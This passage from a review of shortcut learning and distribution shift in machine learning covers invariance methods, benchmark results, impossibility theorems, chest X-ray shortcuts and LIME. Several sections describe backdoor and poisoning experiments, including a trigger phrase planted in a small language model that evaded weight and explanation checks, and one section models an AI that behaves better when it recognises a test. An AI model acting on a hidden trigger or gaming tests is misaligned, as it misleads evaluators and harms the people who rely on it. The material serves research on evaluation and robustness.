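Suppose that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% die without it. If 95% of them receive it, 6% die. If a new policy gives it to only 20%, 21% die. A model that ignores treatment learns the 6% rate, which is wrong under the new policy. A model of P(death | asthma, t), where t is whether the patient receives intensive care, learns the 5% and 25% rates, which stay the same when the policy changes. But the hospital must have recorded the care, and patients who received different care must otherwise be comparable. London noted that the pneumonia records did not include the treatment.

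These methods suggest a reply to Freitas. If an algorithm can find the relations that stay the same, nobody has to read the model and judge which of its patterns will last. Comparing several hospitals should reveal that the make of the scanner is a shortcut, even if no radiologist suspects it. Fokoué (2026) goes further in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that an algorithm must encode causal structure in some form to guarantee good results in new settings, and he recommends IRM as a way to find that structure.

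His theorem depends on strong conditions. It counts a feature as causal if its relation to the outcome is the same in every possible setting, but an algorithm can compare only the settings in its training data. Fokoué accepts that IRM needs sufficiently varied settings. If every hospital in the data sends asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, asthma predicts survival in all of them, and nothing in the data would lead IRM to reject the pattern. The theorem also assumes that the process producing the outcome never changes, an assumption that the new definition of sepsis in 2016 would have violated. Only the approach of Subbaswamy and colleagues could handle the asthma pattern, because it still uses human judgement, about the hospital instead of the model, to tell the algorithm that admission policy may change.

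### How the methods compare with plain training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on a common test called DomainBed. Earlier papers had used different networks, data and tuning, so nobody could tell which improvements were real. DomainBed compared plain training with eight other methods on seven collections of images, each containing several settings, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one setting at a time, trained on the rest and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

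No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. Plain training also beat the best published results on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, for example by cropping them or altering their colours.

They also question whether all their collections are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few cartoons. *WILDS* (2020) addresses this problem with ten datasets of shifts that occur in practice, including tissue samples from a new hospital and photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. The table shows some results from both projects. CORAL is a method that makes a network's internal features have the same averages and correlations in every setting.

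| Test | Plain training | IRM | Worst-group training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, average accuracy | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 67.2% |
| Tumours, new hospital, accuracy | 70.3% | 64.2% | 68.4% | 59.5% |
| Animals, new cameras, F1 score | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 | 32.8 |
| Land use, later satellite images, accuracy in worst region | 32.3% | 30.0% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in worst group | 56.0% | 66.3% | 70.0% | 65.6% |

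The tumour results varied by six to eight points between training runs, so chance may explain some of those differences. The last row, on recognising toxic comments about different groups of people, is the clear exception to the general pattern. There the developers knew the groups in advance and all of them appeared in training, as worst-group training assumes. Even so, the 70% in that row is well below the 92.2% that plain training achieved on average over all comments.

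A low score on new data does not prove that shift is to blame, because the new data may be harder. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to count where the plants grow closer together. Where possible, *WILDS* therefore compared each model with one that had also trained on data from the new setting. On the satellite images, such a model was right 48.6% of the time in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for a model given ordinary training on past images alone. The same kind of network could therefore do much better, but none of the methods achieved this from past data.

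The coloured digits suggest one reason. In DomainBed's version of them, IRM averaged 51.8% over the test settings and plain training 52.0%, barely better than guessing. For every method, developers have to choose values such as λ, and these scores come from the version that did best on held-out data from the training settings. On such data, a model that uses colour scores better than one that ignores it. Choosing instead the version that did best in the test setting raised IRM to 70.2% and plain training to only 58.5%. IRM could find the lasting pattern, but recognising that it had done so took data from the new setting, which developers preparing for a future shift do not have.

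*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties may also worsen a model's predictions everywhere, because they make it fit its training data less well. It proposes using the penalty only to choose among models that already fit as well as possible, and reports results that support this explanation.

A more basic flaw in making features look alike in two places, as CORAL does, is that it can force the model to make errors when the outcome is more common in one place than the other. Suppose that 10% of people were ill in past data and 50% are ill in a new clinic. If a method matches the features perfectly, the model must flag the same share of people in both places. If that share is 12.5%, the model misses at least 37.5 ill people for every 100 people at the clinic. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a different counterexample,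 which shows that matched features and a low error on past data do not ensure success in the new setting. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) tested several kinds of method that use unlabelled data from the new setting and found that they had limited success.

### Twelve years of intensive care

Guo and colleagues ran the comparison on shifts over time in a single hospital, using records of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. Their networks predicted death, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis. Models trained on the first three years continued to perform fairly well on some of these tasks, but their AUROC for sepsis had fallen by 0.09 by 2017–2019.

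They calculated what this would mean on a ward where 11 of 100 patients develop sepsis and the staff act on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data | Patients tested | Sepsis cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, with feature matching to unlabelled records from 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
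| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Adding newer years to plain training raised the AUROC by up to 0.049. With the same years of data, IRM, worst-group training and three kinds of feature matching performed about as well as plain training, some slightly better and some slightly worse. Tuning the penalties on recent past data usually produced penalties too small to affect the model, and larger ones did not help.

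This is good evidence against using these methods to protect hospital models in general, but it comes from one hospital and tests none of the causal approaches. However, *Fair and robust early readmission risk prediction from electronic health records* cites work by Hai and colleagues in which methods from this family helped predict, across hospitals, which diabetic patients would be readmitted.

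### Newer tests and pretrained models

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. It tests two dozen methods on seven datasets of images, text and patient records, in cases where developers do not know which groups matter. On records of patients with heart attacks and related conditions, accuracy on the worst-off group was 93.3% with plain training and 89.9% with IRM. Some methods designed to protect such groups also did substantially worse than plain training.

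They also prove that worst-group training gives no direct protection to a group that the developers leave off the list. For some such group, either plain training does as well on the listed groups, or worst-group training can produce a model that performs worse on the missing group. Not every missing group necessarily suffers, but relevant groups do emerge late. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, new variants and vaccines kept changing which patients doctors needed to tell apart.

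Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, MARLA, starts from a network that has had plain training. It uses a fifth of the training data, set aside for this, and gives most weight to the cases where the network assigned a low probability to the true label. It finds the few directions in the network's internal features along which these cases vary most, then learns a small correction in those directions only. Without any information about groups, it improved accuracy for the worst group by 0.9 points on the heart records and 6.1 points on intensive care records. Gourabathina and colleagues designed both the method and the test, so independent checks would be useful. Their analysis assumes that every group is present in the training data, so it covers changes in the mix of patients but not new kinds of patient.

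Pretraining may be more promising. Developers first train a large network, called a foundation model, on a great many unlabelled examples, for instance by having it predict hidden parts of a patient's record from the rest. They then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller set of labelled cases. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* applied this method to electronic health records and found that it made models more robust to changes in the data over time. This is probably because pretraining covers more of the variety in patients and record-keeping, so fewer new cases are unlike those in the training data.

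It is less clear how far this extends to the largest models. For images and text, Gourabathina and colleagues used ResNet-50 and BERT, which are pretrained but far smaller than the language models of 2026. A larger pretrained model must still learn from past labels how the outcome relates to the input. If those labels come from hospitals that gave asthmatics intensive care, it will learn at least as readily as a small model that asthma lowers the risk of death.

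### What no method can guarantee

Theory helps to explain these disappointing results. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound on how badly a model trained on past data can do on new data. With high probability,

new error ≤ best achievable new error + sampling error + 2 × (change in the relation) + 2 × (distance between the inputs).

The best achievable error is the error of the best model of the same type. The sampling error shrinks as past data grow, but the last two terms do not. The distance between the inputs is the largest difference, over all sets of cases, between a set's probability in the past data and its probability in the new data. On the ward where the share of patients under 65 fell from 80% to 30%, this distance is at least 0.5, so the last term alone is at least 100% and the bound rules out no error rate. The model may still do well there, as in the earlier example, where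 it was right for 81% of patients, but the hospital cannot learn this from the bound in advance.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask what a learner must assume when it has labelled past data but only unlabelled new data. They consider three assumptions: the inputs are similar in the past and new data, some available rule predicts well on both, and the shift is a covariate shift. If either of the first two fails, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two hold. For example, suppose the past data include nobody over 90 and everyone on a new ward is over 90. P(Y|X) may be the same for both groups, and some rule may predict well for both. But many rules fit the past data equally well and disagree about people over 90, and the unlabelled records cannot show which is right.

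They also prove that reweighting can greatly improve a model on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the data available for training look the same in both. Reweighting raised the prediction of the crude model, which gives everybody the same risk, from 9% to 19%. That was correct because older patients on the new ward had the same 25% risk as before. Suppose a second ward has the same mix of ages, but its older patients are there for minor operations and only 5% of them have the disease. The true rate on that ward is 5%, so the prediction is four points too high before reweighting and fourteen points too high after it. The second ward breaks the covariate shift assumption, but nobody could tell that from the patients' ages.

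Correcting a model for shift can remain difficult even under strong assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner assume that the two distributions are closely related and that a small set of candidate rules includes one that is perfect for the new data. The number of cases needed can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also find conditions under which most of those cases can be unlabelled ones from the new setting, which are usually much cheaper to collect.

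The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues apply only to a learner that has no labels from the new setting. A hospital that finds out the true outcomes for a few hundred new patients can check whether a correction has helped and undo it if it has not.

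## Does high accuracy show that a model learned the right pattern?

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. In its past data, 90% of patients with pneumonia had a portable scan, compared with 10% of patients without it. A rule that predicts pneumonia for every portable scan, and no pneumonia for every other scan, is right 90% of the time. A model that examines only the lungs is right 85% of the time, so a developer who chooses by accuracy will pick the rule. A second hospital uses its portable machine for half of the patients with pneumonia and half of those without. The rule is right only 50% of the time there, while the model should still be right about 85% of the time.

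Giving a model both clues does not solve the problem. Suppose that half of the patients have pneumonia and that the two clues are wrong independently. When they disagree, the machine clue is right about 61% of the time. Since both clues are yes-or-no, the model is therefore most accurate if it always follows the machine and ignores the lungs. A larger held-out test set would only make the developer more confident in this choice.

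*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls it a structural failure when the pattern that scores best on past data is not the one developers want. It mentions a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already thought were cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the image, so the most accurate network had to use the ink. It could not do so for new patients, whose lesions nobody has marked yet.

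In these examples the right pattern loses to the shortcut. It is also possible for the two to tie.

### Rules that fit past data equally well

In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a puzzle about two predictions that fit the same evidence. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) retell it with a current date in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, calling something "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally. The two descriptions give different predictions only for emeralds from 2030 onwards.

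Goodman answered the common objection that grue is needlessly complicated by arguing that this depends on the words one starts with. Suppose a language has "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green afterwards. Its speakers would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards", so green would seem the complicated idea to them.

Aaronson and colleagues give an example from machine learning. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel is red in every training and test image. The network may have learned to recognise cats, or it may have learned a rule that recognises cats when that pixel is red and reverses its answer when the pixel is yellow. Both rules classify all the training and test images correctly, but they give opposite answers for every image whose top-left pixel is yellow. Nobody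 seriously expects a real network to fail this way, but the test score can't justify that confidence because it is the same for both rules.

### A proof that past predictions are not enough

In the preprint *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove that two models can agree exactly on every measure calculated from the inputs, predictions and true outcomes in past data, yet differ in deployment accuracy by any chosen margin below fifty percentage points. These measures include accuracy, AUROC and calibration.

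The proof constructs such a pair. Take an input v that is zero for every case in past data, such as a marker for a scanner that no hospital has bought yet. The sound model ignores v. The compromised model is the same except that it adds a multiple of v to its score:

s′(x) = s(x) + W · v(x).

In past data, v is always zero, so the extra term is zero and the models make identical predictions. In deployment, v is 1 for some cases. Suppose a healthy patient's score is −2 in log odds (a 12% risk) and W is 5. After the hospital buys the new scanner, the compromised model gives the same patient a score of 3 (a 95% risk). When Shakhovska and colleagues simulated such a pair, the models made identical predictions on past data, but their accuracies in deployment were 82% and 41%.

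Therefore, no test based only on past predictions can tell the two models apart better than chance. If v is not exactly zero but stays close to zero in past data, the two models' test scores are nearly the same, but the models can still behave very differently in deployment.

This is an existence proof, and Shakhovska and colleagues say they are not claiming that deployed models typically contain such an input. Ordinary training would rarely produce a large W by accident, because an input that is always zero has no effect on the training loss, so its weight stays roughly where it started. The theorem also covers only what people can find out before the shift. A hospital that monitors its model after buying the scanner will see cases where v is 1, and the theorem does not apply to what it can learn from them.

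Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that people must examine how a model reaches its decisions, and that under the theorem's conditions nobody can rule out this kind of failure in a model whose workings a company keeps secret. That conclusion is limited, because someone who can send the secret model invented cases can set v to 1 and watch the prediction change without seeing its internal numbers. Shen's argument for testing assumes this kind of access. But the tester has to think of changing v, and a model may have thousands of inputs or react only to an unusual combination of them. A person who can read the weights of a small model would see W without guessing.

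An attacker can also plant a shortcut. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a simple model, which gives a weight to each short string of letters, to predict which messages in Telegram channels about the war in Ukraine would get the most forwards. They added a rare cue to as many as 80% of the heavily forwarded training messages. When they attached the cue to other messages, the model wrongly predicted heavy forwarding for 88% of them, compared with 28% without the attack. Its accuracy on validation data rose from 73% to 89% because the cue made the task easier, so a developer who relied on that score would have thought the model was improving.

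Shakhovska and colleagues also measured how far the model's weights had moved from a reference profile. This distance rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger, but it stayed below the limit of 0.20 used elsewhere in the paper, so a developer who applied that limit here would not have received an alarm.

### When a rule with few inputs carries over

Aaronson and colleagues look at the opposite question, which is when a rule learned from past data will keep working. Suppose that each case has n inputs, that the true outcome depends on no more than k of them, and that the developer considers only rules with at most k inputs. If a rule fits every training case, then with high probability its error rate is at most ε, provided that the number of training cases is at least about

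(d + k log n) / ε,

leaving out constants and smaller factors. Here d measures how flexible a rule can be once its inputs are fixed, and k log n is the cost of searching for the right inputs. That cost grows slowly. For a rule with five inputs, it only doubles when the number of candidates rises from a thousand to a million.

Earlier theorems gave a similar guarantee for new cases from the same distribution. This one also covers deployment data that differ from past data, as long as the inputs used by the learned rule or the true rule have the same joint distribution as before. Every other input can change completely. The guarantee holds because whether the two rules disagree about a case depends only on the inputs they use, so if the joint distribution of those inputs stays the same, the rate of disagreement does too.

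A rule that depends only on the animal therefore keeps working when the corner pixel turns yellow. The guarantee does not cover the rule that reverses its answer when the pixel is yellow, because that rule also depends on the pixel.

More past data can also make up for some change in the relevant inputs. In the earlier hospital example, if age group is the only relevant input, the developer needs about 3.5 times as many past cases, equal to the importance weight of an older patient. But no amount of past data is enough if it never includes some relevant kind of patient.

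The theorem partly supports Freitas, because it makes a model's reliability depend on which inputs the model uses. Someone who can read a short model knows which inputs to check for changes, while for a network that uses every pixel, they would have to check the whole image. But the theorem's condition also covers the inputs in the true rule, which nobody knows for certain.

A preference for few inputs does not always favour the right pattern either. "Portable means ill" uses a single input, so it is at least as simple as any rule about the lungs. Goodman's objection also remains. If the inputs were the date and whether a stone is an emerald, "green" would need only one of them and "grue" would need both, but someone who recorded the stones differently could make "grue" the rule with one input. Aaronson and colleagues assume that people experience the world through distinct features, such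 as sights and sounds, and do not try to refute the objection. They also prove a version of the theorem for rules that depend on a few weighted combinations of inputs, because single pixels mean little.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The dormant input and the red pixel are artificial examples, but D'Amour and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in ordinary training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out past data. Which model a developer gets may then depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting values and usually the order of the training cases.

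To look for underspecification, researchers trained the same kind of network several times, changing only choices of this sort. They confirmed that the models were about equally accurate on held-out past data, then gave them stress tests. One stress test compares a model's performance on different groups, such as patients with different skin types. Another uses data that differ from past data in a known way, such as images with added noise. A third changes one thing about a case and checks whether the prediction changes when it should not.

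D'Amour and colleagues looked for differences between models that scored about equally well on past data. Suppose five networks all score 90% on past data. If they all score about 70% at another hospital, the likely cause is a difference between the hospitals that affects every model trained on those data. If their scores range from 60% to 88%, the data allowed several patterns and the networks learned different ones. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this second problem, called underspecification, in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They also found that networks that differed only in their random seed could learn different shortcuts.

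External validation becomes weaker evidence when developers update a model. Good results at five other hospitals are some reason to trust a network, but a second network, trained on the same data with a new seed, might do badly at one of them. Developers would have to repeat the external tests after each retraining, even if the new version had the same score on past data.

Underspecification also offers some hope, because when several patterns score equally well on past data, developers can choose the right one without losing accuracy on that data, provided they can tell which it is. In the ink-mark example, by contrast, a network that ignored the shortcut would have been less accurate on past data.

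Later work has begun to identify training choices that affect which pattern a network learns. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which controls how much a network's internal numbers change at each step of training. In one of their datasets, each image contained two handwritten digits and the network had to name the one on the left. The digit on the right was brighter and matched the answer in all but 2.5% of the training images. Networks trained with a higher learning rate relied more on the left digit, and they were more accurate on test images in which the brighter digit no longer predicted the answer. Barsbey and colleagues report the same tendency for other datasets and kinds of network. Their training data included a few images in which the shortcut failed,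 so the networks had some evidence against it, unlike in the red pixel example.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Researchers have studied shortcuts in chest X-rays closely, partly because hospitals produce the images so differently. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

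The higher figure was due in large part to the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, would have given an AUROC of 0.861, because more than 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

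To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues made five training sets with the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall pneumonia rate. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC on held-out images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
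| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks that scored highest on past data tended to do worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia. For the network in the top row, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.552 to 0.730. But the networks were almost certainly using the difference between the hospitals, since their held-out scores were much higher whenever the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed.

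Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise where an image came from, and it identified 99.95% of the NIH images correctly. It used clues such as the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients to mark left and right, but most parts of an image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished portable scans taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images carried distinctive text about the portable scanner. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images. Rudin's example of a network that used the word "portable" probably comes from this study, although Zech and colleagues suggest only that a pneumonia network could learn to rely on whether a scan was portable.

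In 2020, many teams were training networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data assembled this way. The infected patients' images came mainly from figures in scientific articles, and the others came from the NIH. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

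DeGrave and colleagues tested several other explanations for the loss. Simpler models did no better, so the size of the network did not explain it. The Spanish labels could have contributed, because they came from laboratory tests and an infected patient's lungs can look normal on an X-ray. But the loss remained when the researchers counted only the patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. They also swapped the left and right markers between images of infected and uninfected patients. Adding a marker typical of infected patients' images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map alone, because it shows that the marker changed the predictions.

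Taking both groups of images from the same region did not solve the problem. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first collection than on held-out Spanish images. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, tested networks that were each designed to detect one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness of an image. These networks could tell infected patients from uninfected ones in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Careful collection therefore seems to help, although this method can rule out only the shortcuts that its networks are designed to detect. Collecting more images may not be enough, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

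DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external validation can miss a shortcut. Their networks used the position of the patient's body, which differed between infected and uninfected patients in both collections. A network that relied on position would do fairly well at the new hospitals without having learned much about the disease. Similarly, Zech and colleagues note that doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. This shortcut would work in any hospital that treats patients this way, but in an emergency department the network might miss patients who had not yet been treated. Like the asthma pattern, the shortcut would fail because of how people used the model, even if the X-rays from every hospital were alike.

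### When accuracy on old and new data rise together

These studies show that a high score can be misleading, but they don't show how often this happens. Zech and colleagues quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who warned that "current accuracy numbers are brittle". Recht's group had found that well-known classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, may be less accurate on new photographs than people had believed.

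Even so, models that score higher on old data usually score higher on new data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the two scores for a wide range of models and found strong correlations on several variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), on satellite images and on photographs from wildlife cameras. The pattern held across different kinds of network, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue samples from a new hospital.

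This is a good reason to choose the more accurate of two models when nothing else is known about them. It is also evidence against the idea that networks usually gain accuracy on old data by learning shortcuts that fail elsewhere. If they did, the models with the best scores on old data should often have been the worst on new data.

But a strong correlation between accuracy on old and new data does not mean that a model is equally accurate on both. If every model loses twenty percentage points, the correlation is perfect, yet all of them may be too inaccurate to use. Miller and colleagues studied the same *WILDS* satellite images on which plain training did so badly in the worst region. A correlation over a wide range of models can also hide differences among the best ones. Suppose a hundred models have accuracies between 50% and 95% on old data. The overall trend could be very clear even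 if the ten best, the only ones a hospital would consider, differed by several points on new data in a way unrelated to their ranking on old data. Miller and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues.

The correlation can even become negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noise in the data, such as wrong labels, combined with many inputs irrelevant to the outcome can be enough to cause this. One way to understand this is that a flexible model can fit a mislabelled case only by using some irrelevant detail of it. This does little harm until the irrelevant inputs start to behave differently, and then the model's predictions change with them. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error that this can cause in a simple linear classifier.

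Aaronson and colleagues showed both patterns in a single dataset. They used 2024 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regression models on Californians and tested them on other Californians and on Texans. A penalty controlled how many of the 711 columns each model used, and most of the 711 were not in the standard set for predicting income. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

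| Columns used | Other Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Up to about a hundred columns, accuracy rises for both Californians and Texans, as Miller and colleagues would predict. With more columns, it hardly changes for Californians but eventually falls by more than nine percentage points for Texans. The model with the best Californian score uses about 449 columns and is only half a point less accurate in Texas than the best model there. But the models with 102 and 702 columns are equally accurate in California, so a developer who treated them as equally good could have chosen the one that is much less accurate in Texas.

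The larger models used columns whose values differed more between the two states. Some categories appeared only in the Californian data, so the researchers filled those columns with zeros for every Texan, which may explain part of the drop. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association between using fewer columns and performing better in Texas. They do not treat it as a test of their theorem, because they could not observe which inputs determine income.

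If accuracy on old and new data always followed a known line, developers could predict a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data. One of the label-free estimators that Yu and colleagues tested uses a related pattern in how often different models agree with each other. But those estimators performed unevenly, so developers cannot assume that a relation found on one kind of shift will hold for another.

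### Language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and this text may include the questions and answers of a published test. Researchers call this contamination, and it is another reason to doubt a high score. It breaks the rule that test cases must not influence the model, even if nobody intended to cheat. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions and can work out 60% of the others. It would score 0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 60% = 72% on the test but only 60% on new questions of the same difficulty. The drop would look like the effect of dataset shift, even though the new questions were of the same kind.

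Language models can also react to words that never appear in a test. Shakhovska and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to predict which Telegram messages people would forward. They planted a rare phrase in some of its training messages, then tested it on messages without the phrase. Coverage, which is how often a short list of the model's most likely answers includes the right one, stayed between 88% and 90% however many training messages they had altered. When they added the phrase to new messages, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time once enough of the training messages contained it, compared with 39% for a model without the planted phrase.

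They also used a post-hoc explanation method to estimate how much each word contributed to the model's predictions. This method did not reveal the attack either, because they had applied it to ordinary messages, none of which contained the phrase. Explanations are therefore no substitute for testing unusual inputs, unless they cover inputs missing from past data.

A model might also behave differently when it recognises that it is taking a test. In that case the dormant input is whatever distinguishes real use from testing. Suppose that a model gives an acceptable answer 99% of the time when it takes a request for a test and 70% of the time when it does not. If it recognises 80% of test questions, its score will be

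0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 70% ≈ 93%.

If it mistakes 10% of real requests for tests, its rate of acceptable answers in use will be

0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 70% ≈ 73%.

The gap depends on how often the model recognises a test, how often it mistakes real use for one, and how much its behaviour changes as a result. Recognising tests often does no harm if the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If its behaviour changes, adding more questions it can recognise as a test will not bring the score closer to 73%.

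## Do people who inspect a model find its wrong patterns?

Freitas's case for reading a model depends on the reader noticing a pattern that won't last. The pneumonia researchers noticed the rule about asthma, and others have found shortcuts in chest X-rays by looking through the images. But these examples are a biased sample, because shortcuts that every reader missed don't get reported. To measure how often inspection works, researchers give people a model with a known fault and see whether they object to it. How often they do depends on whether they read the model itself or a post-hoc explanation of it, and on whether they already suspect the fault.

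### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a post-hoc explanation method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME works on any model because it never examines the model's internal numbers. It alters one case many times and records how the prediction responds. With a text it deletes words at random, and with an image it greys out patches. It then looks for a simple formula g that reproduces the responses, by minimising

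Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the altered versions z. Here f(z) is the model's prediction, g(z) is the formula's, and π(z) is a weight that counts versions close to the original more heavily. The formula adds up a contribution from each of a few words or patches, usually no more than ten, so that a person can take it in.

Suppose a classifier gives an email a 90% chance of being about atheism. Removing the word "Posting" lowers the figure to 40%, removing "God" raises it to 95%, and removing both lowers it to 45%. A formula that starts at 45%, adds 50 points for "Posting" and subtracts 5 for "God" fits all four results. LIME would therefore report that the prediction depends almost entirely on "Posting".

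The formula describes the model only for emails similar to that one. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a model may be too irregular even there for any simple formula to fit. Greying out parts of an image also won't reveal why a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole image. To check whether LIME is faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words of any product review. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words these models used. This partly answers Rudin's complaint that explanations misdescribe the model, although these models were simple enough to read without LIME.

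### Headers and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues then explained a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of the mistakes classifiers made on these messages and still did not notice the problem.

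In the next experiment, crowd workers chose between this classifier and a cleaned version, trained without many of the words that would not generalize. The original was more accurate on held-out messages, by 94.0% to 88.6%, but the cleaned version was more accurate on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, by 69.0% to 57.3%. Choosing by the held-out score would therefore have meant choosing the wrong classifier. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw six messages, with up to six important words marked for each classifier, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The researchers tried two explanation methods and two ways of picking the messages, with a hundred workers for each combination. Most workers chose the cleaned classifier in all four combinations, and they did best with LIME and a deliberately varied set of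 messages.

Workers could also repair the original classifier. Ten of them marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained it separately for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. Five new workers then did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. The three rounds took a little under eleven minutes of work and removed about 200 words when workers saw the varied messages. Accuracy on the web pages rose substantially, although the workers did not know about those pages. This is close to what Freitas has in mind, because people with ordinary knowledge of a subject judged which patterns would carry over, without labels from deployment data.

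In the best-known test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its twenty training photographs, all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it called a husky. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After seeing explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

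The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so a second look may account for part of it. The students also had unusually good clues, since both mistakes pointed to snow. In all these experiments, the shortcut was one people could recognise as irrelevant once an explanation marked it.

### Source tags on photographs of horses

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see the face.

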